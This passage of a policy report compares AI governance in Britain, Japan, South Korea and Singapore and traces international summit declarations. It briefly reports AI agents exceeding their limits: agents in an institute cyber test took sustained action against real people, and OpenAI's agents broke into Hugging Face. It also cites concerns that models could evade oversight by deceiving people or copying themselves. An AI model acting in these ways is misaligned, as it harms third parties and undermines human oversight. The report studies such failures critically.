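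Sunak mostly used the language of stewardship, presenting safety as something a government owes its citizens. But in a speech a week before the summit, he also warned that in extreme cases humanity could "lose control of AI completely". He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because he doubted anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

The AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce with £100 million of initial funding, and had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. Labour, by then in power, had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and in July 2024 it included such a law in the King's Speech, the annual list of a government's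 planned legislation.

### Growth and security, 2025 to mid-2026

Starmer changed the emphasis in January 2025 with the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote its 50 recommendations. Most were about growth, and they called for twenty times more public computing capacity by 2030, zones where companies could build data centres faster, and a unit to support British AI champions. National dominance fits the plan best of the four framings, but only loosely, because Clifford wanted Britain to be among the countries that build AI, not to surpass the United States or China. He also recommended that the government keep supporting and expanding the institute.

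A month later, days after Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration, ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. They said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its scope did change, but it kept working on the problem of control, and in March 2025 it outlined its approach to technical solutions for both misuse and loss of control.

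The AI Security Institute also grew. During 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. Ministers now justified its work largely by its contribution to growth. When asked in February 2026 about the government's modelling of frontier risks, Narayan replied that the institute works with security experts to ensure that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He said similarly in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that evidence about risks would help Britain unlock AI's benefits while keeping "trust and safety front and centre".

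The promised bill was not in the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda* (2026). DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) explains that the government chose instead to put AI provisions into bills on other subjects. One of these, the Regulating for Growth Bill, would let businesses test new products, including AI, in controlled conditions.

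The growth wording came sixteen months before that speech and may have predicted the missing bill, but Sunak had used safety wording and proposed no bill either. Trump's return to office in January 2025 is another possible cause, since the law would have applied mainly to American companies.

### Seventeen days without new models

The institute's reliance on companies' consent became a serious problem in September 2026. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them, according to a Politico report that Stan (2026) summarizes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An official explained, "Because they're American companies." Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model to selected American organizations without giving it to the institute. By 11 October the administration had reversed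 its request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The interruption lasted 17 days. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue that the institute can no longer take early access for granted and should do more work that does not depend on it. For example, it could build on Inspect, its free testing software, which evaluators in several countries already use, to help British companies that check AI systems become trusted suppliers. It could also research ways to verify developers' claims and trace what AI agents have done.

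MPs want legal powers instead of voluntary cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The report lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The MPs point out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release or action if the institute considers a model dangerous and its developer disagrees.

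A legal power might not have helped in September. A company given opposite instructions by Washington and London would probably have obeyed Washington, because its headquarters and many of its customers are in the United States. Britain could have threatened to ban the company's products, but British businesses and cyber defenders need them. The committee itself notes that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction. A power to demand models would be more useful against a company that was free to cooperate but was unwilling.

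Ministers have nevertheless sought such powers. In October they tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalize those that refuse, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). If an energy company used a model, for example, the model's developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier, even if based abroad.

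Smith objects that Parliament had very little time to examine the clause, and that extra rules could delay British access to the best models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the European Union. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so its 7 percent must have other causes. Adding such a law might affect closer to 4 percent of releases, the difference between Britain and the EU, and perhaps fewer, because the EU has other digital rules that Britain lacks. The objection about scrutiny is stronger, since a power this broad deserves a proper debate.

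### The announcement of 30 November

Burnham's language had been changing for some time before he said that humans must always retain control. In September he said that governments, not technology companies, should take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). The following month the AI minister called frontier AI "a question of national security, also a question of democratic power" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). "Control" here therefore means both people's control over machines and elected governments' control over companies. The second is hard to achieve without legal powers. Ministers were still struggling to agree how far the rules should go (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

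On 30 November Burnham relied heavily on a letter that the institute's directors had written to him the day before. They published it at his request as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, they wrote that nobody knows how to ensure that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend". As evidence that companies already use AI to build AI, they cited OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' usage in September was worth about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. They wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

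Burnham read that qualification aloud to MPs, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But his phrase "dangerous tipping point" sounds more certain than the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day. The primer notes that people still set research priorities and judge the results, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

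The letter makes it harder to claim that wording leads to commitments. The government funded the institute in 2023, and three years later the institute's directors supplied the warning that Burnham made central to his message. The new wording therefore came at least partly from an existing commitment.

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027, built around four guardrails. Most of them correspond to gaps that the MPs had found in Britain's own arrangements 12 days earlier:

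1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The MPs found insufficient controls on how companies train and use models before release, and no power to restrict or halt deployment.
2. Developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly. Britain has no mandatory incident reporting for frontier AI, and too little protection for whistleblowers.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks. The institute has no statutory right of access to models, and nobody has to verify developers' safety claims independently.
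4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The MPs wanted better safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, as when a developer lets anyone download a model, and better ways for injured people to obtain redress.

So Burnham is asking other governments to agree to safeguards that Britain does not yet require. Seeking an international agreement makes practical sense because the most advanced developers are mostly outside Britain. But a British law could give the negotiators something more precise to discuss than four general aims.

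The table sorts the main items in the announcement by what each provides besides words. "Duty" means a rule that somebody would have to obey.

| Item | Kind | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Humans must always retain control | Promise | A principle for other governments to support |
| Four guardrails and the Manchester Compact | Promise | An agreement to seek in 2027 |
| International standards from the institute | Promise with a deadline | Details for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami |
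| AI Cabinet Committee, chaired by Burnham | Promise | A group of ministers to promote AI and manage its risks |
| Testing help for companies and other countries | Promise backed by existing money | An offer that developers can decline |
| A further £500 million | Money | Shared between frontier testing, cyber defence and protection for schools, hospitals and councils |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Duty, once it becomes law | Reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines |

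The money is the firmest item for frontier AI, and it is in addition to £200 million from the last spending review. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how much of the new money the institute would receive. Burnham's office did not mention the October clause on AI developers when it described the cyber bill.

The Compact would need support from the US and Chinese governments. Trump has rejected international control of AI, but his Super Intelligence Force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, so an agreement on reporting incidents may be the easiest to reach. Chinese officials already talk about human control and could accept the first guardrail without changing much. Burnham admitted to MPs that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027, so the standards due before Miami will be the first real indication of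 what he wants.

Early reaction has focused on what Burnham can do in practice. Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) appeared two days after the announcement. Critics had been asking similar questions since the summer. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A parliamentarian writing for PoliticsHome planned a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI on British soil, and the former minister Darren Jones called for a treaty. The Cabinet Office replied to the calls for action that Britain had the "best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.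 That may well be true, but the reply was about funding and did not address the request for rules.

### What permanent control would take

On 2 December the institute's researchers reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). This makes Burnham's principle harder to meet, though it does not refute it, since the principle is a demand and not a forecast. His first guardrail depends on people being able to tell when a system is going wrong. If that becomes more difficult, either researchers will have to find better methods, which the new money may help with, or somebody will have to hold back systems that people cannot adequately oversee. The British government has no general power to hold such systems back.

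The word "always" adds to the difficulty, because it covers every future model, including copies that users have downloaded and nobody can recall. A firmer promise would specify what happens when a developer cannot demonstrate control. For example, a government could forbid a company from running a new model, even internally, until outside experts had confirmed that people could stop it. The four guardrails include no such condition.

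The institute has had to stop its own work for a related reason. In August it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. Staff paused the riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests. Most testing could resume by 1 October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An organization can restore control after a failure if it is willing to stop. A company that fears losing to a rival has a stronger reason to carry on, so a legal power may be needed to make it pause.

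### Scores for the three periods

| Period | Main wording | Institute and access | Frontier AI bill | Control | Evaluation | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | Safety | New institute, voluntary access | Promised in 2024 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2025 to mid-2026 | Growth and security | Larger institute, voluntary access | Missing from the 2026 King's Speech | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Late 2026 | Human control | More money, access interrupted for 17 days | None, but powers proposed in the cyber bill | 1 | 2 | 1 |

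The control score rose from 0 to 1 in May 2024, when leading developers promised at a summit in Seoul to hold back models whose risks they could not keep within limits, and it has not changed since. Oversight scores 1 because developers voluntarily let a public body examine their models. Changes in wording affected what the institute studied, notably when it stopped working on bias, and how ministers justified funding it, but they did not affect what developers had to do.

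The American federal government has the same scores, despite its very different wording. The European Union scores much higher. The number of frontier developers each hosts cannot easily explain the difference between Britain and the Union, since both host few. Britain's most important one, Google DeepMind, is based in London but belongs to an American company. Britain's preference for guidance over detailed statutes, its smaller market and its reliance on American goodwill may explain more.

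The October clause could change the result. If Parliament passes it in the form Smith describes, evaluation and oversight could rise to 3, and to 4 once the government can penalize companies. Britain's first binding duties on frontier developers would then have come a few months after Burnham's new language. But the clause also followed the break-in at Hugging Face and the White House's request in September, which exposed the weakness of relying on voluntary access.

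## Japan, South Korea and Singapore: AI as a partner and as a public good

Japan's government has written more about living and working with AI than most others. In July 2026 ministers repeated their aim of "a society where humans and AI collaborate", and since 2020 the government has funded research on robots intended to live alongside people by 2050. South Korean officials have used similar language about robots, but South Korean law imposes duties on AI companies, while Japan's AI law has no penalties for them. Singapore's government writes mainly about AI for the public good and relies mostly on voluntary guidance. None of the three countries is home to a leading frontier developer, so the wish to protect one cannot explain how they differ.

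### Society 5.0 and the robots of 2050

Society 5.0 is the Japanese government's name for the society it hopes will follow the information age. The name comes from a January 2016 science and technology plan, which listed hunting, farming, industrial and information societies as the first four. The Cabinet Office defines the fifth as a "human-centered society" that achieves economic growth while solving social problems, through a system that "highly integrates cyberspace and physical space". Sensors in homes, factories and roads would send data to AI systems, which would return advice to people and instructions to machines. For example, a village with no bus driver might get a self-driving bus.

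In March 2019 Japan's government adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI to make the country what its Cabinet Office calls an "AI-Ready Society". The document sets out three values (dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability) and seven principles, on subjects such as education, privacy, security and fair competition. Its passage on dignity, which Digital Watch's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* reproduces, rejects a society "where humans are overly dependent on AI" or where AI controls people's behaviour for the sake of efficiency. It says people should instead use AI as a tool to become more capable and creative. The framing is stewardship, with some human primacy and little coexistence.

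Coexistence is much more prominent in Japan's Moonshot programme, which has funded ambitious long-term research since 2020. The programme's third goal, set out in the Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 3*, is to develop AI robots that learn by themselves, adapt, evolve in intelligence and "act alongside human beings" by 2050. An interim target, for 2030, is a robot that over 90 percent of people feel comfortable with. A December 2025 update gave priority to general-purpose humanoid robots that can work in places built for people, according to Robohub's *Robotics roadmaps from around the world*.

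The English version of Goal 3 understates the coexistence described in the Japanese. The Japanese text calls for robots that 人と共生する, or "live together with people", and not just act near them. The verb combines the characters for "together" and "live". Both versions appear on the website of one Goal 3 project, *Co-evolution of Human and AI-Robots to Expand Science Frontiers*. A leaflet from JST, which funds the research, goes further and predicts that humans and AI robots will inspire each other and "become partners in carving out a new way of life".

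But 共生 (kyōsei) is also a very common word in Japanese policy. Officials use it for the integration of foreign residents, for the inclusion of disabled people and in the title of a 2023 law on dementia. These uses all concern people, which could suggest that the government sees robots as members of society. But the word could also mean little, if officials attach it to almost anything they want society to accept. The word alone cannot show which reading is right, so it is better to look at what the government would let AI systems do and who would be responsible for them.

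### Partner or tool?

Japan's AI policies give AI systems no legal standing, no responsibility for what they do and no interests that others must consider, all of which a member of society normally has. The *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), from Japan's Cabinet Office, is the country's first national AI plan, and the Cabinet adopted it in December 2025. One of its four policies is titled "Collaborate with AI". The measures under that policy cover retraining workers, teaching AI skills in schools, deciding who pays when an AI system causes an accident, and studying the effects on jobs. Ministers also wanted Japan to become "the most AI-friendly country in the world", by which they meant a good place to develop and use AI.

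The Moonshot target of 90 percent supports the same reading. It measures success by how people feel about the robots, and only the robots have to adapt. A partnership between equals would also include some measure for the robots.

The strongest evidence for a more ambitious meaning is in *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), also from the Cabinet Office, which ministers adopted on 14 July. The plan describes AI as changing from a tool that helps with documents into "an entity capable of undertaking decision-making and execution" for organizations and society. Ministers promised to explore how humans and AI can build trust, and to study an "AI economic sphere" in which AI agents trade with one another, which would make it harder to call them tools.

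Even so, the plan keeps responsibility with people. A footnote lists three ideas of human responsibility that officials are discussing.

- With a "human in the loop", an employee takes part directly in the process, for example by approving each order.
- With a "human on the loop", employees design the process and watch it, while the agent places the orders.
- With a "human in the lead", people control AI "as a tool" and keep the initiative in decisions, such as what the hospital needs and why.

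The ministers did not choose among the three. Their main text says that people should retain responsibility for decisions, and it puts human agency, including the ability to account for decisions, at the centre of the skills people will need. The *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026), from Japan's Cabinet Office, describes the collaborative society as one that pursues the value only humans can create. In Japanese policy, coexistence therefore means working willingly with a well-designed tool, though the tool may have a great deal of freedom. The difference between the second and third ideas matters more for safety than the word "partner" does, because a person who only monitors an agent may notice a bad order only after the agent has placed it.

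The plan combines the partner wording with a good deal of national ambition. Its subtitle is "A Stronger Nation. Greater Prosperity." Ministers want "AI Sovereignty", meaning the ability to choose and run Japan's own AI without depending too heavily on one country or company. They also want other countries to depend on Japanese chips, equipment and materials. This is milder than the American aim of dominance, because Japan would be indispensable to the leading AI countries without having to surpass them.

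### Does Japanese culture explain the language?

A popular explanation is that Japanese officials write about living with robots because their readers already find the idea natural. In Shinto, Japan's traditional religion, spirits can inhabit natural and sometimes man-made things, so the line between people and objects may seem less sharp than it does in Christianity. Japanese children have also grown up since the 1950s with Astro Boy, a comic-book robot who protects people, while Western audiences had Frankenstein's monster and the Terminator. Buddhist priests have held funerals for broken Aibos, Sony's robot dogs.

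Surveys give this explanation little support. *The Influence of People's Culture and Prior Experiences with Aibo on Their Attitude Towards Robots* (Bartneck, Suzuki, Kanda and Nomura, 2007) reports a survey of 467 people in seven countries. Its 14 questions measured negative attitudes to dealing with robots, to their influence on society and to robots with emotions. Attitudes differed between cultures, but the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive. About half of the respondents came from online communities of Aibo enthusiasts and most of the rest from universities, so none of the national groups represented its country well.

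Because people may give the answer they think they should, MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2009) used tests of how quickly people associate robots or humans with other ideas in *Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?*, which compared staff at a Japanese and an American university. The Japanese staff had much more experience of robots, but both groups had more pleasant associations with humans and linked weapons more strongly with robots. The researchers concluded that attitudes were probably not the main reason Japan has so many robots, and suggested other possible reasons, including history, economic structure and government policy.

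Both studies are old and neither concerns chatbots or agents, but more recent figures on use point the same way. In a survey for the communications ministry's 2025 white paper, 26.7 percent of people in Japan said they had used generative AI, against 68.8 percent in the United States and 81.2 percent in China. Robots are also uncommon in care homes, where the shortage of staff should make them most welcome. Wright reports in *Inside Japan's Long Experiment in Automating Elder Care* (2023) that only about 10 percent of more than 9,000 care institutions in a 2019 survey had introduced any care robot. At the home where he did his research, staff soon gave up a robot for lifting residents because wheeling it from room to room took too long. Low use can have causes other than dislike, such as price or poor design, but these figures make it hard to believe that an unusual fondness for the machines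 is driving policy.

The government does not seem to assume that the public already feels at ease with robots either, since it made public comfort with them a research target for 2030.

A shortage of workers explains the language better than culture does. JST's *Moonshot Goal 3* justifies the research by citing the declining birth rate, the ageing population and the need for robots at dangerous or understaffed sites. The agency's interview *AI robots becoming partners that support life* (2022) opens with the same reason, and the partners it describes are mainly there to help people. Calling a robot a partner may also reassure workers who fear that it will replace them. Culture could still affect which words officials choose, and 共生 is clearly a habit of Japanese policy writing. But Chinese editors have also written of harmonious coexistence with machines, and South Korean officials of living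 with robots, so a uniquely Japanese cause would leave much of the pattern unexplained.

### A law that relies on cooperation

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The law mostly encourages research and use. It created a headquarters for AI strategy, led by the Prime Minister and including the whole Cabinet, and requires the government to write basic plans for AI. Article 13 provides for guidelines on the proper development and use of AI. Under Article 16, the government studies AI trends and cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and can give companies guidance and advice based on its findings.

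The law requires businesses to cooperate with the government's measures, but it sets no fine for refusing and gives the government no special power to take a dangerous model off the market. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's methods as guidance, requests for information and public disclosure. Disclosure can influence a company that cares about its reputation in Japan, but it would probably have less effect on a foreign developer with few Japanese customers. Any penalty would have to come from other laws, such as those on privacy and copyright.

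The European Union's experts published their guidelines on human-centric AI within weeks of Japan's Social Principles. The European guidelines led to a law with fines and recall powers, while Japan's principles led to a law with neither. Ministers in Tokyo still cite the 2019 principles as the basis of their plans, but they think cooperation is a better way to achieve human-centric AI because it lets rules change as quickly as the technology. They call this approach "responsible agile governance".

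Japan has promised more on testing than in any other area. In the first plan, the Cabinet said it would immediately double the staff of Japan's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models, and took the British institute, with about 200 people, as its benchmark. In the second plan, seven months later, the Cabinet promised to evaluate frontier models before they threaten national security and to collect information about their cyber abilities. It also wanted a way to pass the results to the ministries that write rules and guidelines. The promise to collaborate with AI was almost the same in both plans, so it cannot explain the new emphasis. The announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026 fits the timing better, and the second plan has long passages on autonomous cyberattacks and on using frontier models to find flaws in government systems.

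The ministers also promised to keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act because of the risks from highly capable models. They gave no date and did not say whether they might add penalties.

### South Korea: duties without fines, for now

South Korea's coexistence language is older than Japan's AI plans. The goal of a 2007 draft Robot Ethics Charter was the "coexistence and co-prosperity" (공존공영) of humans and robots, to be achieved through human-centred rules. Under the draft, humans and robots were to respect each other's dignity, which goes further than anything in the Japanese plans. The AI ethics standards that the science ministry issued in December 2020 were more cautious. They describe AI as a means for people, but add that this is not meant to excuse human selfishness.

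The AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, hardly uses this language. Its purpose, in a translation that CSET published as *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), is to protect human rights and dignity while "strengthening national competitiveness". Japan and South Korea's robot policies therefore sound more alike than their AI laws do. Both laws nevertheless promote the industry as well as managing its risks, provide for national plans and encourage public bodies to use AI.

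The Korean law goes further in imposing duties on companies. Article 32 requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and to send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. It applies to systems trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the European threshold. When the ministry published its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it said it had considered American standards and advances in the technology. The final decree narrows the duty further by requiring that a system also use state-of-the-art technology and be capable of affecting fundamental rights broadly, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

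Officials called this a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). That is true only if we exclude the European Union, where duties for the most capable models had applied since August 2025.

Article 34 requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI, a category that includes systems for medical care, nuclear plants, hiring, loans and grading pupils. A hospital that uses such a system must have a plan for managing risks, explain results as far as the technology allows, protect users, and put a person in charge of supervising it. The draft decree would require the operator to publish the supervisor's name and contact details, so patients would know whom to call, and to keep records for five years. It focuses more on who the supervisor is than on what they must be able to do, whereas the European rules list the abilities an overseer must have, including being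 able to stop the system.

The ministry has considerable powers on paper, which Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* sets out. If it suspects that a developer has neglected the safety duties, events could go like this:

1. Officials investigate under Article 40. They can visit the company and demand documents and data.
2. If they confirm a breach, they order the company to stop it and put things right.
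3. If the company ignores the order, the ministry can fine it up to 30 million won, or about $21,000.

A fine of that size would not worry a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. The maximum is much closer to China's fines than to the European Union's. An order to stop would matter more, especially to a company with many Korean customers. Korea's privacy commission used similar pressure under another law in February 2025, when it announced a suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

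The ministry is barely using its new powers for now. It announced a grace period of at least a year for investigations and fines, as Yoo (2026) noted in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*. Only cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations, are exempt from the grace period. If a developer saw warning signs in a model that had not yet hurt anyone, the case would probably not qualify for this exemption, although an inspection could do the most good at that stage.

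Critics think this was the intention. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the desired effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". It also cites the renaming of the law's central committee, from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee, as a sign that growth had replaced oversight as the priority. The documents are much better evidence than the name. When the ministry published the draft decree, its minister said it would help make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Companies that were investing heavily had asked for time to prepare.

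That time may not have been enough. On 8 December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, asked the government to extend the grace period beyond January 2027, saying that fines would cause confusion while detailed standards were unsettled. Small companies and start-ups also said they were not ready (김 (2026), *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*). The complaint about unclear standards has some support from outside industry. At an event in November, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, argued that it was unclear who had which duties, and that there were too few procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI system acting on its own causes an accident (김 (2026), *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Her second point is a reason to finish the rules quickly, whereas the employers want them enforced later.

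The law has continued to grow, mainly through provisions that promote AI. Amendments in force since 21 July direct public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy, and provide support for people who have difficulty using AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). In November the strategy committee decided that ministries should generally amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones. Defence is an exception because the Basic Act does not cover it, as 김 explains in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (2026).

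### Singapore: a public good with voluntary tools

Singapore's second national AI strategy, published in December 2023, has the slogan "AI for the Public Good, for Singapore and the World", which is a stewardship framing. *Strategising AI at the National Level* (2025), an article in *Ethos*, the journal of Singapore's Civil Service College, explains that the first strategy, in 2019, concentrated on particular sectors, while the second treats AI as something for the whole economy. The article compares good governance to a steering wheel rather than a handbrake, though governance also needs a way to slow or stop AI.

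Singapore's government has built its AI policy largely on guidance and testing. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026) singles out this emphasis on safety, standards and guidelines, and finds that Singapore has gained a good deal of international influence with limited resources. Its best-known product is AI Verify, free software released in 2022. A company answers questions about how it manages an AI system and runs technical tests on matters such as fairness and reliability, and the software produces a report the company can show customers. AI Verify sets no pass mark and does not certify that a system is safe. A later tool, Project Moonshot, tests large language models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. It is unrelated to the Japanese robot programme. Singapore also has an AI safety institute, based at a university.

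In January 2026 Singapore's government issued a framework for AI agents, one of the first from any government. Under the framework, a bank that wanted an agent to pay its invoices would limit in advance which accounts and tools the agent could use, and decide which payments need a person's approval, especially large ones that nobody can reverse. The bank would also test the agent before use, monitor it afterwards, and train the employees who work with it. This is a more practical account of human control than most governments have given, but the bank could ignore it without breaking any AI law.

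On 22 September 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong wrote on social media that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight". AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026) reports that he was joining the leaders of 19 other countries and the European Commission in a declaration on frontier AI. The leaders asked companies for transparent safety protocols and governments for common standards, and proposed exploring an international institution that could verify compliance. Wong's sentence is nearly the same as the one Burnham used two months later, and both score 0 by themselves. It moved Singapore's framing from stewardship towards human primacy but did not change what developers there have to do.

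Wong has a reasonable excuse, because Singapore has about six million people and could not make an American developer redesign a model. He may achieve more through international standards and tools that other countries adopt. But Singapore can still regulate companies that use AI within its borders, and it has done so when it considered a danger serious enough. In 2024 its parliament banned realistic digital fakes of candidates during elections. It could also make the agent framework legally binding on banks and hospitals, though it might lose some investment. The *Ethos* article acknowledges that voluntary and sector-specific rules raise "questions about their actual efficacy".

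### Scores for the three countries

These scores are for December 2026.

| Commitment | Japan | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1: official guidance asks people to keep responsibility for decisions | 3 for high-impact systems, 1 for the largest models | 1: the agent framework asks for human approval at key points |
| Evaluation | 2: a public institute tests models | 3: developers of the largest models must assess risks | 2: a public institute and free testing tools |
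| Oversight | 2: the government can investigate and advise, but not fine | 3: the ministry can inspect and fine, but mostly will not before 2027 | 1: companies choose whether to share test results |

Japan's score for oversight is the hardest to decide. A 2 seems fairer than the 3 that a literal reading of "must cooperate" would give, because this legal duty is so general and refusing has so few consequences. South Korea gets only 1 for control of its largest models because Article 32 does not mention loss of control, while the preamble to the European Act does. It gets that 1 for the voluntary promises that developers, including Korean ones, made at the Seoul summit in 2024.

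The wording predicts these scores poorly. Japan and South Korea have both promised coexistence with robots, but South Korea scores higher for evaluation and oversight. Japan and Singapore describe AI quite differently but have nearly the same scores. The three countries do not differ on hosting, and Japan and South Korea also have broadly similar legal systems, in which parliaments often pass a "basic act" and leave the details to ministries.

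How the two laws came about may explain more. Members of South Korea's National Assembly introduced 20 AI bills in the months after June 2024, and a subcommittee merged them into one. In Japan, the Cabinet wrote the bill. Legislators who want credit for protecting the public may be more willing to add duties than ministries that depend on companies' cooperation. Consistent with this, the Korean ministry has used the discretion legislators left it to set a high threshold and postpone enforcement. If the ministry lets the grace period end in January 2027, South Korea's three scores of 3 will rise to 4.

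## International declarations from Bletchley to the United Nations

Governments that describe AI very differently at home have often signed the same declarations abroad. The United States, China, Britain, Japan and South Korea all endorsed the declarations of the first global AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the fourth, in New Delhi in February 2026. The Bletchley declaration was mainly about safety, and the New Delhi declaration was mainly about sharing AI's benefits. Human control became the main subject in September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face. Neither the United States nor China signed the declarations on control that other governments issued. Almost all of the promises were voluntary, whatever their wording.

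### Four summits and four words

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", a stewardship phrase that appears twice in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The governments wrote that deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" could cause harm, even catastrophic harm. They asked little of themselves, resolving to study the risks together, develop their own policies, support a research network and meet again.

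China signed the Bletchley Declaration but was not among the governments named the next day in a more practical text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). In that text, ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta recognized the importance of governments and developers working together on testing.

The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul in May 2024, on "safe, innovative and inclusive AI". The title now included two goals besides safety. A longer statement by ministers was more specific than anything from Bletchley about how people might lose control of AI. It described models that could "evade human oversight" by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying themselves without permission. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement.

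The declaration from the Paris summit in February 2025 was titled "Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". Signatories promised to work on access to AI, competition, jobs and energy use. The text kept the term "human-centric", but it cut safety to a short passage that mainly praised the earlier summits and dropped any mention of loss of control. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports 61 signatories to the Paris declaration, including China, India and the African Union.

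The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris, apparently for very different reasons. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough about the harder questions of national security. Vice President Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation and said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", which suggests that the United States found the whole enterprise too restrictive. A refusal to sign is therefore poor evidence of how a government sees AI unless the government also gives its reasons.

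The New Delhi declaration came from the first of these summits to be held in the Global South, according to Nolan (2026) in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. The full text, in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), does not contain the words "safety", "control", "human-centric" or "inclusive". It opens with an Indian principle that translates as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". In the declaration, people are the beneficiaries of AI, and the main danger is that many of them will be left out. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. Signatories mostly "take note" of items such as a charter on access to AI and a shared collection of testing tools, which commits them to nothing.

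This made the text easy to sign. The embassy's list of signatories has 87 countries, including the United States, Britain, China, Russia, Iran and Israel, plus the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91 countries and organizations, presumably because some joined later.

The table follows the four words through the summits and the two declarations of late 2026.

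| Text | "Safety" or "safe" | "Control" | "Human-centric" | "Inclusive" | Signed by |
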